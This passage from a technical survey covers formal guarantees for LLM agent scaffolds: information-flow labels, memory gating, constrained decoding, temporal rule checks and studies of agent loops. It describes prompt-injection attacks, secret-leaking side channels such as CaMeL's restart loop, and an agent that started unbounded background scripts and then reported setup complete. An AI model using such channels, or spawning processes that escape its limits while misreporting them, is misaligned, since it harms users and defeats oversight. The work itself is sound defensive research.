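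These certificates cover workflows of every finite length, with any content in fields that no permission inspects. They assume that tools return the same results under both policies and that each of the agent's calls finishes before the next begins. A lock enforces the second assumption within a running instance, but two instances that use the same bank account could still interfere with each other.

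When no certificate applies, Agenra searches a finite model of possible tool results and human approvals. A Lean proof shows that the search misses nothing in that model up to the chosen length, but the user has to supply a model that covers what the real tools can do. The search also grows steeply with workflow length. In an example with six tools, searching workflows of up to six events took 0.8 seconds and 66,575 nodes, while searching those of up to eight events took 154 seconds and 12.3 million nodes.

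Shivakumar and colleagues tested the certificates on 51 policy changes. The checks certified all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote all 51 changes themselves and caution that the set isn't representative. They also certified one real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised a message quota from 5 to 10, but their model of Dyad leaves out its refunds for failed messages and its timed resets.

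In trials with live models, fixed attacks made an unguarded agent based on Qwen send out a private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra and a simple guard that the researchers wrote by hand each reduced this to zero. The trials therefore don't show that Agenra's verified core blocks more attacks than ordinary code, but its proofs matter for call sequences that nobody tested. Under attack, the Qwen agent completed its task in 5 of 20 runs, whether it had Agenra, the simple guard or no guard.

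## Machine-checked information-flow proofs for arbitrary models

The PocketFlow proof limits which actions an agent can take, but not which information influences them. If email is an approved tool, the policy permits an email that contains a password or one sent because of a stranger's instructions. *Noninterference* requires that changing certain inputs does not change what a given observer sees. For secrecy, the inputs are secrets and the observer is an outsider. For integrity, the inputs are untrusted, such as the text of an invoice, and the observer sees only what should be trustworthy, such as the amount of a payment. Because of the refinement paradox, a proof for an arbitrary model has to vary the data while keeping the model's strategy fixed.

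### Labels

Information-flow systems attach a label to every value. The two basic rules are that sensitive data must not reach unauthorised destinations and that untrustworthy data must not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs. *SPA* (2026) traces the first rule to Bell and LaPadula and the second to Biba. In a simple scheme, a label is a set that may contain S for secret and U for untrusted. A value computed from several others carries the union of their labels. A tool that publishes text can then refuse anything marked S, and a payment tool can refuse anything marked U.

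Suppose a model reads a user's request, a secret salary and an email from a stranger, and then writes one sentence. An arbitrary model could encode the salary in its choice of words or do what the stranger asked, even if the sentence looks like a harmless summary of the request. Inspecting the sentence can't rule this out, so it must carry both the salary's label, S, and the email's label, U. The union of the input labels is also sufficient if the sentence depends only on what the model has read and on random draws unrelated to the data.

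The model's choice of action needs the same label. After reading the email, the model might request a payment of an amount that the user typed. Even though the amount is trustworthy, the decision to pay it may not be. The agents described in *SPA* therefore combine the labels of everything shown to the planning model and check each later tool call against the combined label.

The drawback is that labels accumulate. Once the agent has read one untrusted email, everything it writes is labeled U, and the payment tool rejects all of it. The usual remedy is to have the model read untrusted text in a separate conversation.

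### The LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, build these rules into a small programming language, the LLMbda calculus. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, with a conversation that the program can change:

- `send e` adds the value of `e` to the conversation as a prompt.
- `recv` draws a reply from the model, adds it to the conversation, parses it as an expression and evaluates that expression. A reply can therefore be code.
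- `@e` sends `e` and then receives the reply.
- `fork e` evaluates `e` and then restores the conversation to its earlier state.
- `clear` empties the conversation.
- `l:e` adds the label `l` to the value of `e`.
- `l ? e` tests whether the label of `e` lies within `l`, and `assert l e` stops the run if it doesn't.

The conversation has its own label, the union of the labels of all prompts sent so far. Each reply carries at least this label, and so does everything that code in the reply computes. A program can keep U out of the main conversation's label with `fork (let _ = clear in @prompt)`, which lets the model read untrusted text in an empty side conversation. The result carries U, but the main conversation doesn't unless the program sends the result there. *APPA* (2026) similarly lets an agent make a restricting call in a child branch, so that the restriction applies to the child's label.

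The interpreter also keeps a *program-counter label*, which records the data that determined which branch of the program is running. Its purpose shows in this program, shortened from one of Garby and colleagues' examples, where `secret` is true:

```
let _ = @'Remember: x = false' in
let _ = if ["S"]:secret then @'Set x = true' else () in
@'What is x?'
```

On the second line the program-counter label is S, while the conversation is still public, so the interpreter stops the run without sending the prompt. If it instead raised the conversation's label to S and continued, the last reply would be hidden if `secret` was true and public if it was false. An outsider who could read the reply would then know that `secret` was false. Later code could turn that difference into an ordinary public value and do the same for every bit of a password.

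Changing the first line makes the program acceptable:

```
let _ = @(["S"]:'Remember: x = false') in
```

The conversation now carries S from the start, whatever the secret is. The second line may send its prompt, and the last reply carries S in both cases. The program finishes, and an outsider sees the same thing either way.

### What TIPNI guarantees

The semantics represents the model as a function $M$ that gives the probability of each reply $r$ after each conversation $c$. For every conversation, the probabilities must add up to at most 1. Garby and colleagues assume nothing else about the replies, so a reply may contain copied secrets or hostile code.

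A run then has a probability distribution over final conversations and values. The probabilities may sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the run never finishes or that the interpreter stops it. For a program $e$ that starts with conversation $C$, $\mu_m(C,e)$ denotes this distribution as it appears to an observer $m$. The relation $\sim_m$ holds between two starting points that differ only in parts hidden from $m$.

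TIPNI stands for *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*. The theorem is

$$C_0 \sim_m C_1 \ \wedge\ e_0 \sim_m e_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu_m(C_0,e_0) \smile \mu_m(C_1,e_1).$$

The two distributions are *compatible*, written $\smile$, if some third distribution $\omega$, with a total of at most 1, gives every outcome at least as much probability as each of them does. If both programs always finish, compatible distributions are equal.

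For example, suppose the model picks a public bit with equal probability, and the program loops forever if the bit is 0 and the secret is 1.

| Secret | Observer sees 0 | Observer sees 1 | Run never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The distributions are compatible because the first gives each of the two visible outcomes at least as much probability as the second does. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish. In this example, that test would find that the probability of seeing 0 is 1/2 in one case and zero in the other, and would report a leak even though the secret affects only termination.

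They also prove a limit on such leaks. Half the sum of the differences between the visible probabilities is at most the average probability of not finishing. Both are 1/4 in this example, so it reaches the limit.

The proof of TIPNI uses a second semantics that skips a computation as soon as its label becomes invisible to the observer and substitutes a dummy value. This semantics never uses hidden data, so it gives the same distribution $\omega$ from both starting points. Skipping work can only make a run more likely to finish, so $\omega$ is at least as large as both real distributions.

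The theorem holds for every program in the calculus, including the rejected one above. The interpreter runs that program and stops it just before the forbidden step.

### Guarded tools and the insulated version

Some tasks, such as "pay the bill in this file", require an agent to act on untrusted data. The calculus therefore includes `endorse`, which can remove the U from a value. Once a program uses it, untrusted data can influence results that count as trusted, so the integrity half of the theorem no longer holds.

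*Insulated* TIPNI, which is TIPNI restricted to observers who ignore integrity labels, preserves the secrecy guarantee. Secrets don't reach public outputs, except through termination, whatever text an attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. The proof requires the integrity and secrecy parts of a label to be independent, and `endorse` changes only the integrity part. `endorse` also cannot remove a U that comes from the program-counter label. Code that a model writes after reading untrusted text runs under U, so an `endorse` inside that code has no effect.

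Programmers can use the labels to guard tools. For example, the payment tool could begin with an `assert` that neither the payee nor the amount is labeled U. If the agent's plan contains no `endorse`, even a fully compromised model cannot bypass that check, and changing the invoice cannot change an amount that passes it. But a model that always requests 500, whatever the invoice contains, also satisfies noninterference, so the agent still needs its budget check.

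A programmer can limit an endorsement to a short list of values. With eight permitted invoice categories, an attacker who controls the invoice can pass on at most three bits through the choice of category. The program has to endorse the value first and then release the trusted copy only if it is on the list. Checking the untrusted value first would put U into the program-counter label and make the endorsement useless. Garby and colleagues have not yet formally proved the bound, and the method doesn't work for account numbers or amounts, which can't be limited to a short list.

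Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against an agent written in the calculus, tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking the endorsement of those contents stopped the attack. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed actions that the agent's plan would never contain, so those cases barely tested the labels. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL, an earlier defence based on labels and a separate quarantined model. This comparison favours the new agent because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

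### What the Lean proofs of the calculus leave out

Garby and colleagues checked both versions of TIPNI in Lean. They also proved that their interpreter produces the distribution given by the semantics, if the replies follow $M$ and the draws are independent. This interpreter is a Lean program and calls the model directly, so the theorems are about the code that runs, except for the network request.

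Whether a program terminates can still reveal a secret, and how much leaks depends on the code around the interpreter. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL restarts a blocked plan from an ordinary Python loop that its labels don't cover. An attacker can learn another bit from each restart and eventually obtain the whole secret. Garby and colleagues' own agent retries only on made-up data, before it reads the real accounts.

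The semantics has no clock, so it does not model timing. The observer sees only the final conversation and value, not what the model's provider receives during the run. Tools are functions that update a record inside the program, so a run that stops early has no visible result in the semantics, although a real agent might already have sent an email.

### PerMIT

*PerMIT* protects an agent's long-term memory, where a malicious instruction can lie dormant until a later session. The protected model plans and calls tools. Instead of untrusted text, the scaffold gives it a *handle*, a reference that reveals nothing about the content. A second, quarantined model with no tools searches the untrusted memory. Before the agent can use untrusted content, a gate shows the user the exact value, its source and the tool it is for, and asks them to accept or reject the value.

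The first theorem, *Action Integrity*, guarantees that in any single run, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either a value the user typed or a value the user accepted, byte for byte, for that tool. The acceptance isn't tied to a particular task, time or set of other arguments. Once the user has accepted 60 for the payment tool, the agent may pay 60 again without asking, so this theorem doesn't keep total spending within 100.

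The second theorem, *Reasoning Integrity*, compares two runs $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ whose untrusted content may differ in any way:

$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2).$$

$\mathrm{DT}$ is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided. $\mathrm{Beh}$ contains the protected model's operations, its tool calls and the replies it received. Untrusted content can therefore affect the protected model only through something recorded in $\mathrm{DT}$. A displayed attack can still do harm. If a forged invoice persuades the user to accept a payment, the records differ and the theorem does not apply.

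Both theorems assume that the scaffold labels content by its source, that stored items never change, and that the display shows the value that will be used. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever accepts a value wants exactly that value for that tool. This may not hold when a language model operates the gate in the user's place. Reasoning Integrity requires the same typed input, schedule and random coins in both runs. Neither theorem covers timing, termination or a compromised scaffold.

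The Lean proof covers the core system for one user. *PerMIT* acknowledges that nobody has machine-checked the match between this Lean model and the semantics in the paper, and lists ten differences. For example, if the user accepts one argument and rejects another, the paper's rules keep the accepted value for later use, but the Lean model does not. In the Lean model, the user's decisions depend on an event's position in the run, and a pen-and-paper argument extends the result to users who react to what they see. The proofs about memory shared among many users are also pen-and-paper.

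The formalisation uncovered mistakes. In one earlier version of the rules, the protected model received an acknowledgement whenever someone pasted text. An attacker could have changed the model's behaviour by pasting or not pasting, without changing the display record, so Reasoning Integrity would have been false. The researchers corrected the rule. Both groups offer their Lean code on request.

### Do both runs use the same strategy?

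| | Garby and colleagues | *PerMIT* |
|---|---|---|
| The model is | a probability for each possible reply | a function that chooses the next operation |
| It depends on | the current conversation | its past operations and replies, its current view, and random coins |
| Treatment of randomness | compares distributions | uses the same coins in both runs |
| What may differ between runs | data hidden from the observer | untrusted memory, tool outputs, pasted text and the quarantined model's answers |

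Both approaches meet the requirement. In the LLMbda calculus, the same $M$ supplies the replies in both runs. If $M$ allows only one reply to each conversation, TIPNI reduces to an ordinary comparison of two runs under one fixed strategy. In PerMIT, both runs use the same function and coins, so the comparison holds run by run.

The calculus also gives the right verdict on the three one-bit scaffolds that the possibilistic test could not tell apart. It lets the scaffold publish the answer of a model that hasn't read the secret, and blocks the other two, whose output carries S. (It would block the scaffold that encrypts the secret even if the model chose a good key.)

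However, $M$ is less general than an arbitrary strategy, because its reply depends only on the current conversation. If a model service read a secret in a forked conversation and repeated it in the main one, the calculus would label that reply public. PerMIT allows its protected model to remember everything it has seen, but treats the quarantined model as a separate party. If one service runs both models and shares memory between them, the protected model could act on text that the scaffold never gave it. Both guarantees therefore depend on the provider keeping the conversations separate, which neither Lean proof can establish.

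## Constrained decoding and output validation as enforced assumptions

A scaffold's designer has to trust the provider to keep conversations separate, but software can enforce an assumption about the form of an answer. Let $P$ be such an assumption, for example that the answer is either Finish or a payment of 1 to 100. Three different programs let the rest of a proof rely on $P$:

```
# trusted
havoc answer
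assume P(answer)

# validated
havoc answer
if not P(answer): answer := Rejected

# constrained
havoc answer
assume P(answer) or answer is CutOff or answer is DeadEnd
```

In the constrained program, a decoding engine stops the model from generating text that violates $P$. For a requirement $Q$ to hold after the call, the conditions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{trusted:}\quad & \forall a.\ P(a) \Rightarrow Q(a)\\
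\text{validated:}\quad & (\forall a.\ P(a) \Rightarrow Q(a)) \wedge Q(\mathrm{Rejected})\\
\text{constrained:}\quad & (\forall a.\ P(a) \Rightarrow Q(a)) \wedge Q(\mathrm{CutOff}) \wedge Q(\mathrm{DeadEnd}).
\end{aligned}
$$

| Program | What the proof can use | New outcome | What the designer trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Every answer satisfies $P$ | None | The model |
| Validated | Every accepted answer satisfies $P$ | A rejection | Nothing new, if the proof covers the check |
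| Constrained | Every complete answer satisfies $P$ | A dead end or a cut-off answer | The decoding engine |

The constrained program still contains an `assume`, but it is now an assumption about a conventional piece of software.

Agent developers use both kinds of enforcement. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that validates the model's XML output against a schema and, on failure, sends the model the error message and asks again. These retries need a limit. *Prober.ai* (2026), a writing tutor, combines the two by constraining the format with OpenAI's structured-output mode and then dropping, on the server, any quotation that doesn't appear verbatim in the student's essay. The server check is needed because the schema can require a quotation to be a string but can't compare that string with the essay.

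### How the mask works

A language model generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter between these two steps. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains, the filter checks for each token whether the text so far plus that token would still satisfy the constraint. It returns a mask of ones and zeros, and the software gives every token marked 0 a probability of zero before picking. Generation ends when the software picks an end marker, which the mask allows only after a complete legal answer.

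For unfinished text, the test is whether some continuation makes it legal. Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, write this as a condition on each token $t$ that the mask allows after the text $s$:

$$\exists w \in V^*:\ s \cdot t \cdot w \in L,$$

where $L$ is the set of legal answers and $V^*$ contains every finite sequence of tokens.

The engine can't try every $w$, so it tracks its position in the grammar. A format without nesting needs only a finite automaton, in which each state determines what may come next. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how one engine, Outlines, compiles a schema into such an automaton. Brackets nested to any depth need a pushdown automaton, whose stack records which brackets are still open.

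Tokens complicate constrained decoding because they don't line up with the grammar's symbols. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stay Within Your Bounds* that a token may be a whole symbol, several symbols, part of one, or a string that crosses the boundary between two. Their engine therefore stores the automaton's state, its stack, and the part of the current symbol that the model has already written.

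In a small example, the legal answers are `Finish` and `Pay(n)`, where `n` is a whole number from 1 to 100 without leading zeros. The vocabulary consists of `Sure`, `Finish`, `Pay`, `(`, `6`, `0`, `60`, `)`, `0)` and the end marker.

| Text so far | Tokens the mask allows | Example of a blocked token |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Finish`, `Pay` | `Sure` begins no legal answer |
| `Pay` | `(` | The end marker, because the answer is incomplete |
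| `Pay(` | `6`, `60` | `0` would be a leading zero |
| `Pay(6` | `6`, `0`, `)`, `0)` | `60` would make the amount 660 |
| `Pay(60` | `)` | `0` would make the amount 600 |
| `Pay(60)` | The end marker | Everything else |

The token `0)` crosses a boundary, since it finishes the number and also closes the bracket.

If `)` is removed from the vocabulary, `Pay(60` is still the beginning of a legal answer, but no sequence of tokens completes it, because `0)` would make the amount 600. Kato and Tarashima's condition prevents this by blocking `60` after `Pay(`. An engine that only compared characters with the grammar would allow `60` and then be unable to complete the answer.

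Real vocabularies usually include a token for each character, so dead ends seem more likely to come from contradictory constraints. If a scaffold requires a payment of at least 60 when only 40 remains in the budget, and doesn't allow Finish, no legal answer exists and a correct engine blocks every token at the start. This contradiction would act like `assume false` in the trusted program, but in the constrained program it produces an outcome that the scaffold can handle.

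### Running out of tokens

Suppose the model may generate at most four tokens, not counting the end marker, and picks `Pay`, `(`, `6` and `0`. The mask allows each token, but the result, `Pay(60`, is only a prefix of a legal answer. According to Kato and Tarashima, earlier engines stop at the limit. Collura and colleagues compare several widely used engines, including Guidance, Outlines and XGrammar, and find that none of them takes the number of remaining tokens into account. A higher limit doesn't necessarily help, because the model can use the extra tokens to open new structures. Without a limit, it could keep adding items to a list forever.

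TruncProof solves this by adding a second condition to the mask:

$$\exists w \in V^*:\ s \cdot t \cdot w \in L \ \text{ and }\ |s \cdot t \cdot w| \le N,$$

where $N$ is the token limit. Before generation starts, it calculates the fewest tokens needed to complete each part of the grammar, using a shortest-path algorithm. The method works for grammars that a parser can read by looking one symbol ahead, which include JSON.

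Collura and colleagues extend the idea to all context-free grammars. Their estimate of the tokens still needed may be too high but is never too low. The engine may therefore discard a prefix that it could have finished, but it never keeps one that it can't finish within the token limit. They prove that every output is legal, and that the engine returns an output whenever the initial estimate is within the limit.

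With such an engine, the proof no longer needs the CutOff branch. But forcing an answer to end can change its content. In the example, only one token remains after `Pay(6`, so the mask allows `)` and `0)`. If the model would have generated `0` and then `)`, it may now generate `)` and pay 6 instead of 60. A scaffold would have rejected the incomplete text `Pay(60`, but it will execute `Pay(6)`. Kato and Tarashima acknowledge that their mask doesn't ensure correct content, and combine it with search methods that look further ahead.

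### Rules that depend on earlier calls

JSON Schema is a standard language for specifying what JSON data is allowed. A schema can limit each amount to between 1 and 100, but the engine applies it to each output separately. If the payment agent relied on this schema instead of its budget check, the model could output Pay(100) five times and spend 500.

The scaffold could write a new schema before each call, with a maximum of `100 - spent`. This works if the engine enforces the maximum correctly and nothing else changes `spent` during the call. However, the scaffold still has to track its spending, and the original budget check enforces the same limit without relying on the engine.

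Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which applies rules about earlier calls while the model is generating a new one. In one example, a customer-service agent may read an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer.

For models whose token probabilities are available, Agent-C uses a grammar to restrict the form of the tool call. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C discards arguments of the wrong type. Agent-C then adds the completed call to the record of earlier calls and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the record is consistent with the rules. If it is, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the agent makes a dummy call that only records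 an error.

Agent-C constrains the form of a call but validates the call itself against the history. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so for their models Agent-C checks whole calls and repeats the request if a call fails the check.

Write $\tau \vdash \Psi$ if the record $\tau$ has at least one continuation that satisfies the rules $\Psi$. The main theorem is

$$\tau \vdash \Psi \ \text{ and Agent-C returns the call } c \quad\Rightarrow\quad (\tau \text{ followed by } c) \vdash \Psi.$$

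This guarantees the order rule with every model, because no later step can undo reading an order too early. The guarantee doesn't extend to a rule that every opened file must later be closed. Agent-C always allows the model to open a file, since a later call could close it. If the model then tries to stop with the file still open, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. By a second theorem, every run that ends *normally* satisfies all the rules, but the theorem doesn't cover runs that end in an error state.

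Kamath and colleagues proved both theorems by hand. They assumed that no other process changes the tools' data, so the proofs don't cover two agents sharing one bank account.

Agent-C's rule language can add two numbers, but it cannot sum the amounts of all earlier payments. Rules can call functions that read a tool's current state, so a developer could write a function `within_budget(amount)` for the payment agent and require it to return true before each payment. The budget guarantee would then depend on that function being correct.

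Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules.

| Model and tasks | Obeyed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Completed the task, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
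| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The theorem already predicts perfect compliance, so the 100% figures mainly test the implementation. The completion rates are more informative because they show that blocking forbidden calls didn't prevent these agents from finishing their tasks. In 17 further retail scenarios, a user tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29.4% of them without Agent-C and in none with it.

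The checks slowed the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds for the unrestricted agent.

### How faithfully engines implement a schema

A proof about constrained output assumes that the engine enforces the whole schema. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software. No finite number of trials can establish that an engine allows exactly the legal answers for a schema, so they counted how many schemas each engine accepted and how often it then produced valid output.

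They also ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, each covering a feature of the language. An engine is *over-constrained* if it blocks a legal value and *under-constrained* if it allows an illegal one. The first three columns of figures below are for GitHub schemas with 30 to 100 fields, and the last two are for the test suite.

| Engine | Schemas accepted | Valid output, of all schemas | Valid output, of accepted schemas | Categories with a refused schema | Categories with an illegal value allowed |
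|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% | 25 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 74% | 37 | 7 |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% | 3 | 38 |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% | 42 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% | not tested | not tested |
| No engine | 100% | 38% | 38% | – | – |

The percentages come from one run per schema, and timeouts count as failures, which explains much of Outlines' low score. The open-source engines were tested with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and OpenAI's engine with OpenAI's own model, so the results for the two groups aren't directly comparable.

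The last column matters most for a safety proof. A refused schema produces an error before the agent does anything, and an over-constrained engine only makes some tasks harder. An under-constrained engine makes the proof's assumption false without warning the designer. Geng and colleagues note that such an engine leaves compliance to the model, which may produce valid output anyway, but an adversarial model would not. XGrammar's 38 categories are partly due to its accepting almost every schema, since an engine can't wrongly enforce a schema it refuses.

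These figures date from early 2025, and the engines have changed since then. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports that, on a function-calling benchmark, every call a model made with the engine had arguments that matched their schemas. Without the engine, the rate was 22 to 67%, depending on the model. The result comes from the engine's developers and covers only that benchmark's schemas, so it doesn't establish that the engine now handles every feature in the test suite. Even when all arguments matched their schemas, function-calling accuracy was 33 to 86%.

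Commercial services also support only part of JSON Schema. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from documents, and found that each service rejected some schemas. None of the output was valid for company filings, whose schema has 369 fields.

*Prober.ai* says that OpenAI's mode returns a valid object "on every call". A proof shouldn't rely on that unless the provider's documentation also rules out refusals, errors and answers that stop at the token limit. The safest design constrains the output and then runs an ordinary validator on the finished text. If the engine lets invalid output through, the scaffold rejects it instead of acting on it. The proof then depends on the validator, and the engine only makes rejections rarer.

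### When probabilities matter

A mask can change the relative likelihood of legal answers. Suppose a model begins 90% of its answers with `Pay`, but follows it with `(` only 1% of the time and usually continues in ordinary prose. In the other 10% of answers, it writes `Finish` and stops. If every answer beginning `Pay(` is legal, then without a mask 10% of all answers are `Finish` and 0.9% are legal payments, so about 92% of the legal answers are `Finish`. With the mask, `(` is the only token allowed after `Pay`, so 90% of answers are payments.

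Researchers disagree about how much masking harms quality in practice. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that masking can favour well-formed answers with worse content. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) attributes the loss in quality to prompts that ask for a structured format, not to the mask. Geng and colleagues found that masking slightly improved accuracy on most of their reasoning tests.

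A worst-case proof is unaffected, because it covers every legal answer, however likely. But a success rate measured without the mask needs to be measured again with it.

If a model's probabilities are available, one can calculate more than a worst case. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has some property. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

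$$\mu(t_1 \cdots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_1 \cdots t_{i-1}).$$

BEAVER starts with an empty response, which has probability 1, and builds a tree of possible responses. At each step it takes the most probable text that it hasn't yet dealt with. If the text is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is a complete response, BEAVER tests whether it has the property. At any moment,

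$$\text{total } \mu \text{ of responses that passed} \ \le\ \Pr(\text{property}) \ \le\ 1 - \text{total } \mu \text{ of responses that failed}.$$

Suppose BEAVER has found that the payment agent's model answers Pay(60) with probability at least 0.70, Finish with at least 0.15 and Pay(500) with at least 0.05. The remaining 0.10 belongs to texts it hasn't checked, so the probability of Pay(60) is between 0.70 and 0.80.

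The search stops when no remaining text has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reach the same tolerance with fewer runs of the model. A small tolerance doesn't guarantee narrow bounds, because many unlikely texts can add up to a large total probability. With a tolerance of 0.001, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic response from Qwen3-4B were 0.684 and 0.908.

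BEAVER was tested on five open-weight models, using prompts designed to elicit private email addresses, insecure code or toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9. For toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on random sampling, while running the model less than a quarter as often. Each toxicity or insecure-code prompt took about two minutes, with responses limited to 32 tokens. The computation required grows quickly with response length.

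BEAVER's bounds apply to one set of weights, one prompt and the model's unmodified probabilities, so they don't apply to output generated with a mask. To cover more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sample randomly from a fixed collection of adversarial prompts and calculate a confidence interval. An attacker can still write a prompt that isn't in the collection. In an agent, each call's prompt also contains earlier answers and tool results, so bounding the success rate of a whole run would require bounds for many possible histories.

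Language models normally give every token a positive probability, so Pay(500) is always possible unless rounding reduces its probability to zero. BEAVER can at best show that it is unlikely for a particular prompt. A correct mask or a check in the scaffold rules it out for every prompt.

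## Evidence from running systems: endless loops, unfinished tasks and unmodelled effects

The theorems give conditions under which a scaffold stops, makes progress or stays within its limits. We have to observe running systems to learn whether the scaffolds people write meet those conditions and what drawbacks enforcing them has.

### Loops without a bound

The payment agent stops whichever model it uses, because the scaffold counts the calls. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched published code for agents that lack such a count. They define an *infinite agentic loop* as a path through the program that can keep making model calls or tool calls, or keep adding to the history, with no effective limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyses source code without running it.

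IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common representation, because many agent frameworks leave loops implicit. For example, a developer may only register two steps and declare that each can lead to the other. The tool then builds a graph of the program and looks for cycles that an agent can reach and that contain something costly. It checks whether each of these cycles has a limit that applies to the whole cycle. A language model discards candidates that look harmless, and people review the rest.

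An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit. In the open-source project Bisheng, for example, a loop calls the model again whenever its reply contains a web search request, and adds each reply to the history. The loop ends only when a reply contains no such request. IAL-Scan therefore treats the model's choice as demonic, at least for termination.

A limit in the wrong place doesn't help either:

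```
while true:
    draft = run_agent(task, max_calls = 5)
    if judge(draft) is Acceptable: stop
```

The inner agent makes at most 5 calls, but its counter resets on each pass of the outer loop. If `judge` is also a language model, it can reject every draft and keep the program running forever. A proof of termination therefore needs a variant for the outer loop too.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, totalling 33 million lines of code. The static analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers examined each one independently, discussed their disagreements, and confirmed 68 of the 74 (91.9%), across 47 projects. In the other six, the code had a limit that the tool had not detected.

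| Kind of loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 |
| Cycle in a workflow graph | 9 |
| A message that starts the agent again | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated runs of an agent | 5 |

The frameworks involved generally offer a limit on turns or iterations, but developers had left it out, disabled it or applied it to only part of the cycle.

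The 91.9% is the share of reports that were correct, and doesn't measure how many loops the tool missed. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, which probably underestimates how common the problem is. The researchers found seven more cases by checking alerts from two other methods, and they checked only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate. The filtering step's results also varied between runs. Two repeat runs on the same candidates kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases, and runs with other language models kept between 41 and 54.

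The researchers confirmed the cases by reading code, so a confirmed case is a loop that *some* sequence of model answers would keep going. This doesn't establish how long the loop would last with a particular model.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports a small experiment in which agents ran continuously in February 2026 while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory and scheduled jobs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and unrestricted command-line access.

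The researchers made four attempts to trap agents in a loop. One agent, asked to watch its files until nothing changed, stopped after about three minutes. Two agents that had to compare notes stopped after about six minutes, and two that had to answer each other's messages ended the exchange themselves after about an hour. In the remaining attempt, an agent that had to keep updating and checking a file started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete.

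These four attempts show a kind of loop that a limit on model calls would miss. The scripts continued without calling the model again, so a scaffold could have reached its limit and stopped while the scripts were still running. The attempts can't establish a rate, and the researchers didn't intend them to.

### A protocol that never finished

A scaffold can also be so strict that it lets nothing through. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a protocol meant to prevent a coding agent from declaring a task finished without evidence. One model coordinates, a second writes the patch and a third reviews it. Only a conventional program, the State Gateway, may change the official record of progress. It accepts a report only if the report matches the current task, the exact patch, the message that assigned the work and the current version of the record. Finalisation also requires a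 separate process to confirm that the agent's recurring trigger has been paused.

The experiment compared LoopSkill with two simpler set-ups on 20 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Each run had a time limit of 1,800 seconds. Afterwards, a separate process checked the patch against tests that the agents had not seen, whether or not the agent had declared the task finished. Two runs produced no valid score.

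| Set-up | Correct patches |
|---|---|
| One ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Coding agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

LoopSkill produced a correct patch in seven of its 19 scored runs, but the scaffold never finalised any of the 19 or reported success.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the 19 failures by the step that blocked them:

| Step | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and identifying tasks | 6 | A set-up request did not fit the required format |
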